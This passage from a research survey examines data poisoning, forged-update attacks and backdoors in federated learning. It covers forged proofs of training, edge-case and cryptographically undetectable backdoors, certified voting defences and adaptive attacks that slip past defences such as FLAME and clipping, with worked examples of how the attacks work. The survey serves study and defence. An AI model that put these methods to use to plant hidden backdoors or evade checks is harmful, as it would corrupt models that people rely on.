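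Later work showed this was too optimistic. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) identified fundamental vulnerabilities and pointed out that the original protocol had no formal security analysis. For example, a forger can hide deviations within the tolerance the verifier has to allow. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) classifies possible forgeries, including some in which the forger makes up the sequence of models and then fabricates training data to match.

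A successful forgery also makes the log unreliable as a record of the training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how two valid logs for the same model can then list different examples, so that the model apparently both was and was not trained on a given example. Even an unforgeable log would suit federated learning poorly, because the verifier needs the client's examples to repeat the training steps.

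### Honest computation on false data

All these methods can show at most that a client ran the right program on some data. A client knows any dataset it invents, so it can satisfy the definition in *ZKBoost* as easily as an honest client can. Signatures could prove who supplied the data, and *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) argues that safe systems should require them. The paper adds that genuine users may still supply misleading data, for example to promote a product or a political view.

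Even a perfect check of every client's computation would change neither the lower bounds on the error nor the breakdown point. The proofs of the lower bounds compare pairs of situations in which a malicious client sends only messages that an honest client might send. The malicious client can produce those messages by training faithfully on the data that the honest client would have had, so it would pass the check.

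Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved this for a broad class of losses, including some that are not convex. Data poisoning alone forces an error of order

(f/n) · G²/μ.

They also proved that the trimmed mean with momentum keeps the lasting error to this order even when malicious clients can send anything, provided their share stays clearly below one half. For these losses, then, verification can improve the best guarantee on the lasting training error by at most a constant factor.

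The same paper considers false records at otherwise honest clients. If b of each client's m records are false, the unavoidable error grows by an amount of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients among one client's genuine records. If a tenth of all records are false, they do more harm when they all belong to a tenth of the clients than when they are spread evenly, provided that clients differ from one another more than the records within each client do.

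### When false data can replace a forged update

The 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues shows that, in one kind of federated learning, an attacker who can steer the shared model to some target by forging gradients can also use false data to bring it as close to that target as they like.

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each of N users has a personal model θₙ and all of them share a global model ρ. Training minimises

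L₁(θ₁) + … + L_N(θ_N) + λ(‖ρ − θ₁‖² + … + ‖ρ − θ_N‖²),

where Lₙ is the loss on user n's data and λ determines how strongly the personal models and the global one pull on each other. In each round, user n reports the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ), and the server moves ρ against the sum of the reports. The theorem also covers a penalty on the plain distance instead of its square. It has four main conditions.

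- Each user's loss is convex. A convex loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The server's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, is constant.
- The forged gradients converge, that is, they settle down to a fixed value.
- A user who supplies enough data consistent with some preferred model gets a personal model as close to it as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, whatever data the others supply. The paper calls this local PAC* learning and proves that linear and logistic regression have the property.

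Under these conditions, and for any fixed data from the other users, a converging gradient attack can bring ρ to a given target if and only if there are datasets that bring ρ arbitrarily close to that target.

The proof uses an intermediate attack, in which the attacker reports gradients as if its personal model were some fixed θₐ. In the opening example of ten clients, nine honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1, and the attacker wants ρ to be 50. At ρ = 50, each honest user reports a gradient of 2λ(50 − 1) = 98λ, for a total of 882λ. For ρ to stay there, the attacker's gradient must settle at −882λ.

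In the first reduction, the attacker turns this gradient into a model by finding a θₐ that would produce the same report. Solving 2λ(50 − θₐ) = −882λ gives θₐ = 491. Because the losses are convex, a point where the gradients sum to zero is a minimum. Training therefore also ends at ρ = 50 if the attacker reports as if its model were 491 from the start.

The second reduction turns the model into data. The attacker fills its dataset with the answers that a user with the preferred model 491 would give. If the task is to predict y from x, every example has y = 491x. With enough of these examples, honest training gives the attacker a personal model close to 491, and ρ ends up close to 50. (The converse is easier, since an attacker can always send the gradients that poisoned data would produce.)

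The theorem does not limit how much false data the attacker needs, but in practice a small amount can be enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues had ten honest users train a digit classifier on 6,000 images each. With 2,000 false examples, an eleventh user made the global model classify every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. These examples contained impossible pixel values, and an attack with valid pixel values needed far more data.

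Either attack can fail despite the equivalence. When the penalty is the plain distance, no user's gradient can be longer than λ, so the global model behaves much like a geometric median. The researchers' gradient attack failed against this version. This robustness protects against both forged gradients and false data, whereas a proof of honest training would not have protected the system with the squared penalty.

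### Impossibility results for poisoned data

Researchers had already proved limits on what any algorithm can achieve against forged gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues translated two of them into limits for data poisoning. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that, once honest users have supplied enough data, the distance between ρ and the average of their preferred models is essentially at most

C × (the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models).

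No algorithm can give such a guarantee if at least half the users are malicious, and none can achieve a C below f/(n − f).

With two malicious users among ten, C must be at least 1/4. The earlier example, in which two clients send 1 and eight send 0, shows why if the numbers are read as the users' preferred models. If the eight are the honest users, they all agree, so the guarantee requires an answer of 0. But if the two who sent 1 are honest and two of the eight are malicious, the honest average is 0.25, so an answer of 0 is wrong by a quarter of the distance between honest users. In both cases, every user, including the malicious ones, may have trained honestly.

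### Neural networks

The equivalence theorem does not cover whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's list of weights but not its behaviour, so there is no single preferred model to recover from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues say the theory essentially applies when clients train only the last layer, if the attacker can create inputs that produce any chosen signal at that layer.

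*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested how closely false data can imitate forged gradients in networks that train all their layers. The attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose true gradient resembles it. Often there is no close match. The experiments used CIFAR-10 images, which consist of only 3,072 numbers each. A typical network has far more weights than that, so most gradients do not correspond to any image.

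Even so, the attack caused training to collapse in three of four runs with ordinary gradient descent and averaging, when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. With MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% malicious contributions, 5% drastically reduced accuracy.

Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step, made a large difference. The table gives the best accuracy a small network reached with Adam and averaging when the attacker used the same strategy with either forged gradients or poisoned images. Accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, and guessing would score 10%.

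| Malicious share of each batch | Forged gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

In this case, proof of honest training would have prevented nearly all the damage. The poisoned images mainly slowed training. With a 20% share, the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with four without an attack.

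An attacker may not even need to change the images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the attacker could only replace some correct labels with wrong ones, and in each round it chose the labels that would most obstruct training. On small networks trained with median or trimmed-mean aggregation, this did nearly as much damage as a well-known gradient attack.

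That result probably makes the two kinds of attack look more alike than they are. The gradient attack used a fixed formula and did not adapt to the aggregation rule, so a better-designed one might have done more harm. The trimmed mean discarded only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attacker's share went up to 45%. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for the same total number of false labels, an attacker often did more harm when choosing which examples to mislabel from a larger pool. A few wrong labels at each of many clients would presumably also be harder to notice.

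### Where false data do less harm

The experiments with Adam suggest that forging updates can be much more powerful than poisoning data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the two attacks differ in their effect on generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on the honest clients' training data and its loss on new data. This is compatible with the lower bound from 2024, which concerns how well training minimises the honest clients' loss.

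Boudou and colleagues analysed convex losses and the rule that averages whichever n − f updates vary least. When at least a third of the clients are malicious, the worst forged updates can cause a generalisation error that exceeds the worst from data poisoning by a factor of order

(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f)).

Leaving out constants, this is about 2 when 34 of 100 clients are malicious, 2.1 when 40 are, and 5.2 when 49 are. The proof does not cover smaller shares. In a simulation with 15 clients, forged updates did considerably more harm at every share tested, but it remains open whether the advantage there is more than a constant factor.

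Forging helps attackers because it lets them react to the honest clients' messages. In the proof, the malicious clients change their behaviour completely when a single honest example changes. The final model then depends heavily on that one example, which is a sign of poor generalisation. Clients that must train on a fixed dataset cannot switch like this, and their gradients change only gradually as the model changes.

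False labels are an even weaker attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers malicious clients that train faithfully on genuine inputs with wrong labels. Peng and colleagues proved that, for a standard linear classifier, a poisoned client's gradient is at most some distance A from the honest average, however many labels are wrong. If a share δ of clients is malicious, plain averaging has a lasting error of order δ²A², measured as the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient.

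No algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² · min(A², ξ²), where ξ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. When clients' data differ greatly, A and ξ are of similar size, and no such algorithm can improve on plain averaging by more than a constant factor. The known bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is 1.6 when 10% of clients are malicious and 25 when 40% are.

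Experiments with ten clients, one of them malicious, were consistent with this. When each client held a single class of images, plain averaging was the most accurate of the rules tested, though less accurate than without an attack. When the classes were evenly mixed, plain averaging did worse than the robust rules on the linear classifier.

Once verification stops clients from forging updates, a server whose clients differ greatly may do best to return to plain averaging, because it does not shut out honest clients with unusual data and it works with secure aggregation. However, the bound on A depends on the size of the inputs, which clients could exaggerate, so they would also have to prove that their inputs lie within a normal range.

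### What a proof is worth in practice

Boudou and colleagues recommend combining such proofs with robust learning. Each client would prove that its data lie in an allowed range and that its updates match a dataset it committed to at the start. A client bound to one dataset could not recalculate its false data in every round, as the attackers of Bouaziz and colleagues and of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attackers who had to choose their false data in advance only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks. Range checks also help, since the attacker of Bouaziz and colleagues did less damage the more tightly they restricted the images it could use.

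A commitment at the start suits a hospital with a fixed archive better than a phone whose owner types new text every day. It gives no protection in principle where the equivalence theorem applies, because the attacker there needs only one fixed dataset. But to choose that dataset, the attacker has to know or estimate how the other users will influence the model.

Commitments can also make clients accountable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a model's provider commits to the training data and the weights and proves that the training was correct. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights. If a federated system worked this way and someone discovered a backdoor, the server could ask every client how many of its examples contained the trigger. An attacker could not swap its dataset for a clean one before answering.

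This would reveal who supplied the examples, but someone would still have to decide whether they were false. A doctor can re-examine an X-ray with a suspicious label, but there may be no agreed answer to questions such as which comments count as hateful. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that in such cases an attacker can always claim that its data reflect its honest opinion, and that excluding the data as outliers could exclude a minority's views.

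## Can a hidden, targeted fault in the model be ruled out?

Suppose that one in every 100,000 images sent to a classifier shows a plane of one particular airline, and an attacker has made the classifier label all of these planes as trucks. This raises its overall error rate by only 0.001 percentage points. The bounds on average error discussed earlier usually permit far more error than this, so they cannot rule out such a backdoor. To rule it out, a defender needs either a way to find backdoors in the finished model or a guarantee for individual predictions.

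### Small changes that affect only rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls faults of this kind edge-case backdoors. They affect natural inputs that a model would normally classify correctly, but each of these inputs is unlikely to occur. The attacker avoids inputs that could never occur, because these are easier to recognise as foreign.

A small example shows how a network can contain such a fault. Suppose the last layer combines two signals, x₁ and x₂, into a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means "plane" and a negative one means "truck". Both weights are 1. An ordinary plane produces the signals (1, 0) and scores 1, while a plane from the rare airline produces (1, 1) and scores 2. If the attacker changes w₂ to −2, the rare plane scores −1 and the model calls it a truck, but the ordinary plane still scores 1. Any w₂ below −1 would have this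 effect. If the rare plane's signals were (1, 0.1), w₂ would have to be below −10. The attacker therefore needs a smaller change when the rare input's signals differ more from those of ordinary inputs.

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that make a classifier fail. Take a fully connected network, a set of ordinary examples and a set of r rare ones. Assume that for each rare example, some change to the input of length below ε would make the network output the attacker's label. Then the attacker can also get these labels on the unchanged rare examples by altering the weights of one layer, without affecting the outputs on the ordinary examples. The size of the alteration is at most

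ε√r / ρ,

where ρ measures, roughly, how easily that layer can tell all the examples apart. With ε = 0.1, r = 100 and ρ = 2, it is at most 0.5. The proof makes the layer respond to each unchanged rare example as it would have responded to the adversarial version.

If no small change to a model's weights can backdoor it, the model must therefore also have no adversarial examples. Ruling out backdoors is then at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples, which Wang and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

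The theorem requires the signals that the examples produce at the chosen layer to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are examples, ordinary and rare together. A layer of 512 neurons can meet this condition for at most 512 examples, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images. The altered model may also change the labels it gives to ordinary inputs outside the chosen set. The theorem shows only that harmful weights exist. The attacker still has to get the server to adopt them, which is easy under plain averaging but harder if the server limits the length of updates.

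### Searching the finished model

A server could try to inspect the model before releasing it. Wang and colleagues proved that this is hard in the worst case, even for a defender who has a function g that gives the right answer for every input. For ReLU networks, a common type in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, checking whether the network agrees with g on all inputs between 0 and 1 is NP-hard.

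The proof uses 3-SAT, a type of puzzle in which true-or-false variables must be given values that meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For each puzzle, Wang and colleagues construct a network that differs from g on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that could always find such a difference when one exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

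But this result does not rule out useful detectors. Although some networks are hard to check, those that an attacker can produce through federated training may be easier. The result also counts every departure from g as a backdoor, including ordinary errors, whereas a practical detector only needs to catch the backdoors that attackers plant.

Wang and colleagues' other hardness result concerns gradient-based searches, which follow the slope of the network's output towards suspicious inputs. Consider a neuron that stays at zero unless the average of 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, exceeds 3/4. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens less than once in 10⁴² tries. Below the threshold the neuron's output is flat, so the gradient doesn't show where to look. (Wang and colleagues' proof sketch puts the threshold at 1/2, which random inputs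 would exceed half the time, but a higher threshold works.) Someone who read the weights directly might still notice such a neuron.

### Experiments with rare inputs

In 2019, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that clipping updates and adding a little noise largely stopped attackers who tried to replace the model with a single enlarged update. Wang and colleagues responded the following year with attacks on five tasks.

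| Task | Clients (per round) | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
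| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about the city of Athens | A word with negative connotations |

Some attackers only poisoned their data, mixing mislabelled rare examples with ordinary ones. Others also controlled the training and repeatedly pulled their weights back to within a fixed distance of the shared model, so that their updates would not exceed a length limit.

The backdoors succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious. Attackers who took part less often needed longer training but still succeeded. With one attack every ten rounds, carefully tuned updates got past clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median and weak noise. Krum even helped the attacker, because whenever it selected the malicious update it discarded all the honest ones. Poisoned data alone got past clipping and the geometric median. Krum stopped it, and MultiKrum stopped it on the photographs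 but not on the tweets.

The attack weakened as more honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of the same planes, because training on them erased the backdoor. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these pictures. Wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrower ones, but more accurate on their main task.

The defences that did work harmed honest clients. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the model did badly on WOW planes. Strong noise suppressed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images.

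These experiments covered the leading defences of 2020, and Wang and colleagues did not claim that their attacks would beat every possible defence. Researchers are still working towards a general theory of backdoors in federated learning, for example in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025).

### Raising the chance of any bad outcome

Another result applies to every training method, whatever defences it includes. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, consider any bad outcome, such as a wrong label for one particular input, that has some probability μ without an attack. They proved that an attacker who controls f of n clients can raise this probability to

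μ^(1 − pf/n).

The number p limits how far, statistically, each malicious message may depart from what that client would honestly have sent. With p = 1 there is no limit, and an attacker who controls half the clients can raise a probability of 1% to 10%.

The formula is easy to check in a simple case. Ten clients each have a 50% chance of holding a misleading example, and the model gets the attacker's chosen input wrong only if all ten do. Without an attack, the probability of this is 1/1,024. An attacker who controls five clients gives them all misleading examples and leaves the other five to chance, which raises the probability to 1/32, the square root of 1/1,024. This matches the formula.

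In general, the attacker works by trial and error. Each time a malicious client must send a message, the attacker draws one that the client might honestly have sent and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model has the desired fault, the client sends the message; otherwise the attacker draws again. An honest client could have sent any of these messages, with correct labels, so a filter cannot reliably remove them without also removing honest ones.

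The table gives the probabilities that the formula guarantees the attacker when p = 1.

| Share of clients controlled | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.1 in a million |
| 10% | 1.6% | 4 in a million |
| 25% | 3.2% | 32 in a million |
| 50% | 10% | 1,000 in a million |

A small group of attackers gains very little from this method, but the figures are only a guaranteed minimum. An attack designed for a particular system may do far better, and under plain averaging one client can do almost anything.

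The theorem also rests on several assumptions. The outcome must already be possible without an attack, since the formula leaves a probability of zero at zero. A fault that requires an elaborate coincidence, such as a response to one secret pattern, may start with a probability so low that the guaranteed increase is worthless to the attacker. The attacker must be able to draw samples from the same distributions as all the clients' data. It chooses which clients to control at the start, and the theorem guarantees only that some group of f clients can produce the increase, not that every group can. The step that turns the clients' messages into a model must be free of hidden randomness.

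However, the attacker does not need the honest clients' actual data. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, it does not need their individual updates either, because it can run its simulations from the current shared model. Secure aggregation therefore does not prevent the attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict cryptographic sense. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

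One way to do this uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the model that treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. Otherwise, the decision stands. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature, so it cannot discover the backdoor by testing the model. It might notice the extra component if it examined the network's structure.

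Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It works for a network with one hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed training but chooses fixed weights that look random and contain a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the decision. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

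A malicious client has much less control than this company, which chooses the network's structure, or at least its random starting weights, and delivers the finished model. In federated learning the server makes these choices, and each client contributes one update among many to a model that the other clients keep training. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave traces that known statistical tests can find. Their theorems therefore don't show that a client can plant an undetectable backdoor, but they do mean that clients can't rule one out if the server is malicious.

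A client that can replace the whole model under plain averaging comes closer to the company's position, but it still can't change the network's structure. It therefore can't add the extra layer that Goldwasser and colleagues' general method uses to make a backdoor survive further training.

They also describe a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. The user runs the model on several noisy copies of each input and averages the answers, which masks small changes that would otherwise activate a backdoor. However, an attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can design the backdoor to respond to larger changes.

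### Letting separately trained models vote

A certified defence also makes backdoors harmless without finding them, but it assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients rather than on the size of the trigger. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduces one based on voting.

1. The server picks k of the n clients at random and trains a complete model with these clients alone. It can use any training method, including plain averaging.
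2. It repeats this with many other random groups of k clients.
3. To classify an input, it asks every model for a label and returns the label with the most votes.

A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups it belongs to. In the worst case, which the proof assumes, the client controls these models completely.

With six clients and groups of two, there are 15 possible groups, and each client belongs to five of them. If all the clients are honest and the vote is 13 to 2 for "plane" over "truck", one client that turns malicious can switch at most five votes, and "plane" still wins by 8 to 7. If the honest vote is 12 to 3, the same client can make "truck" win by 8 to 7. Each switched vote reduces the lead by two, so the lead must be more than ten to withstand one malicious client. Two clients together belong to nine groups, so withstanding two malicious clients would take a lead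 of more than 18, which is impossible with 15 votes.

In general, let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. With f malicious clients, the share of groups that contain at least one of them is

a = 1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k).

The prediction cannot change if the winning label's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2a. Cao and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger number of malicious clients from the vote shares without knowing more about the training method.

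The argument also works in reverse. If the server observes a lead greater than 2a after an attack, it can conclude, without identifying the malicious clients, that the same label would have won had they been honest.

Even 100 clients can form 17 trillion different groups of ten, so for larger systems Cao and colleagues train models for a random sample of groups and allow for sampling error. Their main test on MNIST used 1,000 clients and 500 models, each trained with ten clients. If 20 clients are malicious, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one of them, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. The vote met this condition and gave the correct label for 88% of the test images. This is the certified accuracy, below which accuracy on the test images cannot fall whatever the 20 malicious clients do. Because of the sampling, there is at most a 0.1% chance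 that any of the certificates is wrong. A single model trained with plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

The guarantee no longer holds well before half the clients are malicious. On MNIST, certified accuracy reached zero at 61 malicious clients out of 1,000. On a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, with each model trained on a pair of clients, it reached zero at nine malicious clients. Even when all the models agree, the guarantee requires more than half of them to be trained without malicious clients. With nine malicious clients, only 210 of the 435 possible pairs are clean, which is less than half.

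These certificates are compatible with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues. If the correct label has a large enough lead for every dataset the honest clients might hold, the probability of a wrong label is zero, which leaves the attacker no initial probability to increase. If that probability is above zero, the vote must be too close to certify for some of those datasets.

### What the guarantee costs

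On MNIST, the server had to train 500 models instead of one. Each client belonged to five groups on average, so it did about five times as much training as it would have for a single model with every client taking part in every round. Classifying one image also means running all 500 models, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but would be very demanding for a phone keyboard. Training only 100 models gave much weaker guarantees, while training 1,000 was hardly better than training 500.

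The groups must also stay small, however large the system is. In a large population, a random group of k clients contains no attackers with a probability of about (1 − f/n)^k, which must exceed one half. If 1% of clients are malicious, a group can have at most 68 members, and if 10% are malicious, at most six. Because each model learns from so few clients, the vote is less accurate than a single jointly trained model when nobody attacks.

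Differences between clients make this worse, because models trained on different kinds of data disagree more often, which shrinks the leads. Cao and colleagues tested this by giving 90% of each digit's images to one tenth of the clients. Certified accuracy fell but was still 83% with ten malicious clients out of 1,000.

The guarantee is probably weakest on rare inputs, which edge-case backdoors target. MNIST's test images resemble its training images, so most models agree on them. But if only one client in 1,000 has pictures of a certain airline's planes, only about 1% of groups of ten include that client. If the other groups' models get these planes wrong, they outvote the few that recognise them.

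No certified defence can avoid this, because a prediction that could change if one client's data changed is by definition not certified against one malicious client. So when a correct answer depends on one honest client's data, the system cannot both use that data and certify the answer. The problem of the unusual honest client therefore also applies to single predictions.

### Choosing the groups better

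FLCert, a later voting method, can put each client in exactly one group, so each malicious client can corrupt only one vote. If 20 groups vote 15 to 4 for "plane" over "truck", with one vote for another label, five malicious clients in different groups can change the vote to 10 to 9, and a sixth in another group can make "truck" win. Clients avoid the extra work because each trains only one model, but there must still be more than twice as many groups as attackers. To protect against one attacker, four hospitals would need at least three groups, so at least two hospitals would have to train alone.

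FLCert assigns clients to groups pseudorandomly, which works poorly when the clients' data differ greatly. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MNIST with 100 clients who each held only two of the ten digits. The digits were split into five pairs, with 20 clients for each pair. A random group of five clients has only about a 4% chance of covering all ten digits, and a model trained without any eights is unlikely to vote for one.

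The paper's own method, also called CARVY-FL, mixes the clients deliberately. Each client first trains the starting model once on its own data and sends the resulting update to the server. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and clusters clients with similar updates. It then builds groups by taking one client from each cluster, trains a model for each group and combines the models' predictions by voting. The table compares the two methods when each client has 50 training images.

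| | Random groups (FLCert) | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no malicious clients | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Malicious clients tolerated with certified accuracy above 80% | 2 | 5 |
| The same, above 60% | 3 | 9 |
| The same, above 20% | 5 | 9 |

Putting similar clients together instead reduced accuracy to 26.7% even without an attack, because most groups had no examples of the digit in question. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as random grouping at a similar certified accuracy. The clustering sometimes failed on this dataset, but the guarantees in those runs were still better than with random groups.

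Nakada and colleagues also ran a real backdoor attack, in which a small square in the corner of an image was meant to make the model output a chosen label. Against a single shared model, one to three malicious clients succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With eight malicious clients, the success rate against CARVY-FL was about 50% lower than against random groups on MNIST and about 40% lower on Fashion-MNIST. With ten or eleven, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than random groups. The researchers had spread the attackers over different groups, so ten of them could control half of the 20 votes, whereas random assignment puts some attackers in the same group.

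CARVY-FL's certificate has a weakness that random grouping avoids. The proof assumes that a malicious client can affect only one group, but the server forms the groups using the updates that clients send at the start. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can influence which cluster it lands in. A misleading update could presumably also shift the boundaries between clusters and so change several groups. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore holds only against clients who start attacking after the server has fixed the groups.

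Clustering was also easier in the tests because clients of different types had no digits in common. People's typing habits overlap much more, so the clusters would be harder to find. Clustering requires the server to see each client's first update individually, which secure aggregation would prevent. With random groups, the server can use secure aggregation within each group, with some loss of privacy.

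## How have the proposed defences fared against attackers who adapt to them?

Voting systems such as FLCert certify individual predictions against any attack by a limited number of clients. Most other defences don't guarantee individual predictions, so researchers judge them mainly by attacking them. The results depend heavily on the attacker. A server that rejects very long updates will stop an attacker who sends one, but an attacker who knows the limit will stay below it. Since 2017, adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, have defeated most of the well-known defences in at least some tests.

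### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Krum (2017) judges each update by its distance from other updates, measured across all the weights at once. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that in a large model this can let an attacker hide a large error in a single weight. Suppose a model has a million weights and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is then 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A malicious update could match the honest average in every weight except one, where it is wrong by 7. Its distance from a typical honest update would also be about 10, although the error in that one weight is 700 times the usual difference.

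In their repair, Bulyan, the server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates. Then, for each weight, it averages only the values closest to the median, so a single wildly wrong weight no longer gets through. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, so fewer than a quarter can be malicious.

Attackers can get around defences that drop extreme values by keeping every weight within the range honest clients send. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) summarise a 2019 attack of this kind called *A Little Is Enough*. The attackers estimate how much honest updates vary in each weight, then all shift their own values by an amount within that variation. For example, suppose eight honest clients send the numbers 1 to 8 for one weight and two malicious clients both send 7. A trimmed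 mean that drops the two largest and two smallest values returns about 5.3, while the honest average is 4.5. A 7 would not look suspicious, since an honest client sent one too.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes and re-tests two stronger attacks. In 2020, Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker pushes against the direction honest clients are moving the model, as far as the server's particular rule allows. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr refined this in 2021 by also fitting the direction of the push to the data in every round. One version of their attack needs no knowledge of the rule. It keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other.

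Such attacks can do more damage when honest clients' data differ more. Khan and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence and 20% of clients malicious. When the clients' data were moderately uneven, Fang's attack lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%. When the data were very uneven, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, and the 2021 attack lowered it to 51%.

### Attacks on clipping and filtering

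Several newer defences withstood these attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) chose four of these defences for *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*.

- FLAME clips every update to the median length, then keeps only the largest group of updates that point in similar directions.
- MDAM has clients send running averages of their gradients. The server averages the n − f of these that lie closest together, judged by the largest distance within the group.
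- FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and removes clients whose updates keep departing from the prediction.
- Centred clipping pulls in distant updates, and one can combine it with bucketing.

An attack based on the 2021 method failed completely against the first three, so Yang and colleagues applied the same principle to backdoors. The attackers start from an update that contains a backdoor and move it towards the honest average until it is no more unusual than the honest updates. With 5% of clients malicious, the backdoor had a 75% success rate in a FLAME-protected model for CIFAR-10, compared with 13% for an older backdoor attack. The model's ordinary accuracy was practically unchanged at 70%.

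MDAM was harder to break. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor's success rate was only 1% when 10% of clients were malicious, but 99% when 20% were. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 14% with 5% of clients malicious to 67% with 10%. Against FLDetector, a backdoor reached a success rate of 84% on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients were malicious, even though these attackers knew neither the defence nor the honest updates.

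Yang and colleagues attacked centred clipping, aiming to ruin overall accuracy. With the clipping radius set to 10, a tenth of the clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11%, which is close to random guessing. Bucketing did not help, as 5% of clients still reduced accuracy from 92% to 10% on FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by thousands of people.

A much smaller radius, 0.1, stopped nearly all the damage on Fashion-MNIST but prevented the CIFAR-10 model from learning, leaving it only 12% accurate even without an attack. The radius must be large enough for the model to learn and small enough to limit attacks, and none of the five settings achieved both on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues describe a version of the rule that pulls updates towards zero. The original pulls them towards the server's current estimate of the average honest update, which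 leaves an attacker less room when the estimate is good.

Yue and colleagues tried a server that switches between existing rules according to what it observes. They also designed an attack on it, called Trapsetter, which steers training towards a model that is close to the honest one but performs badly. Trapsetter reduced accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier attacks, and they warn against regarding existing defences as secure.

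### Small pushes that add up

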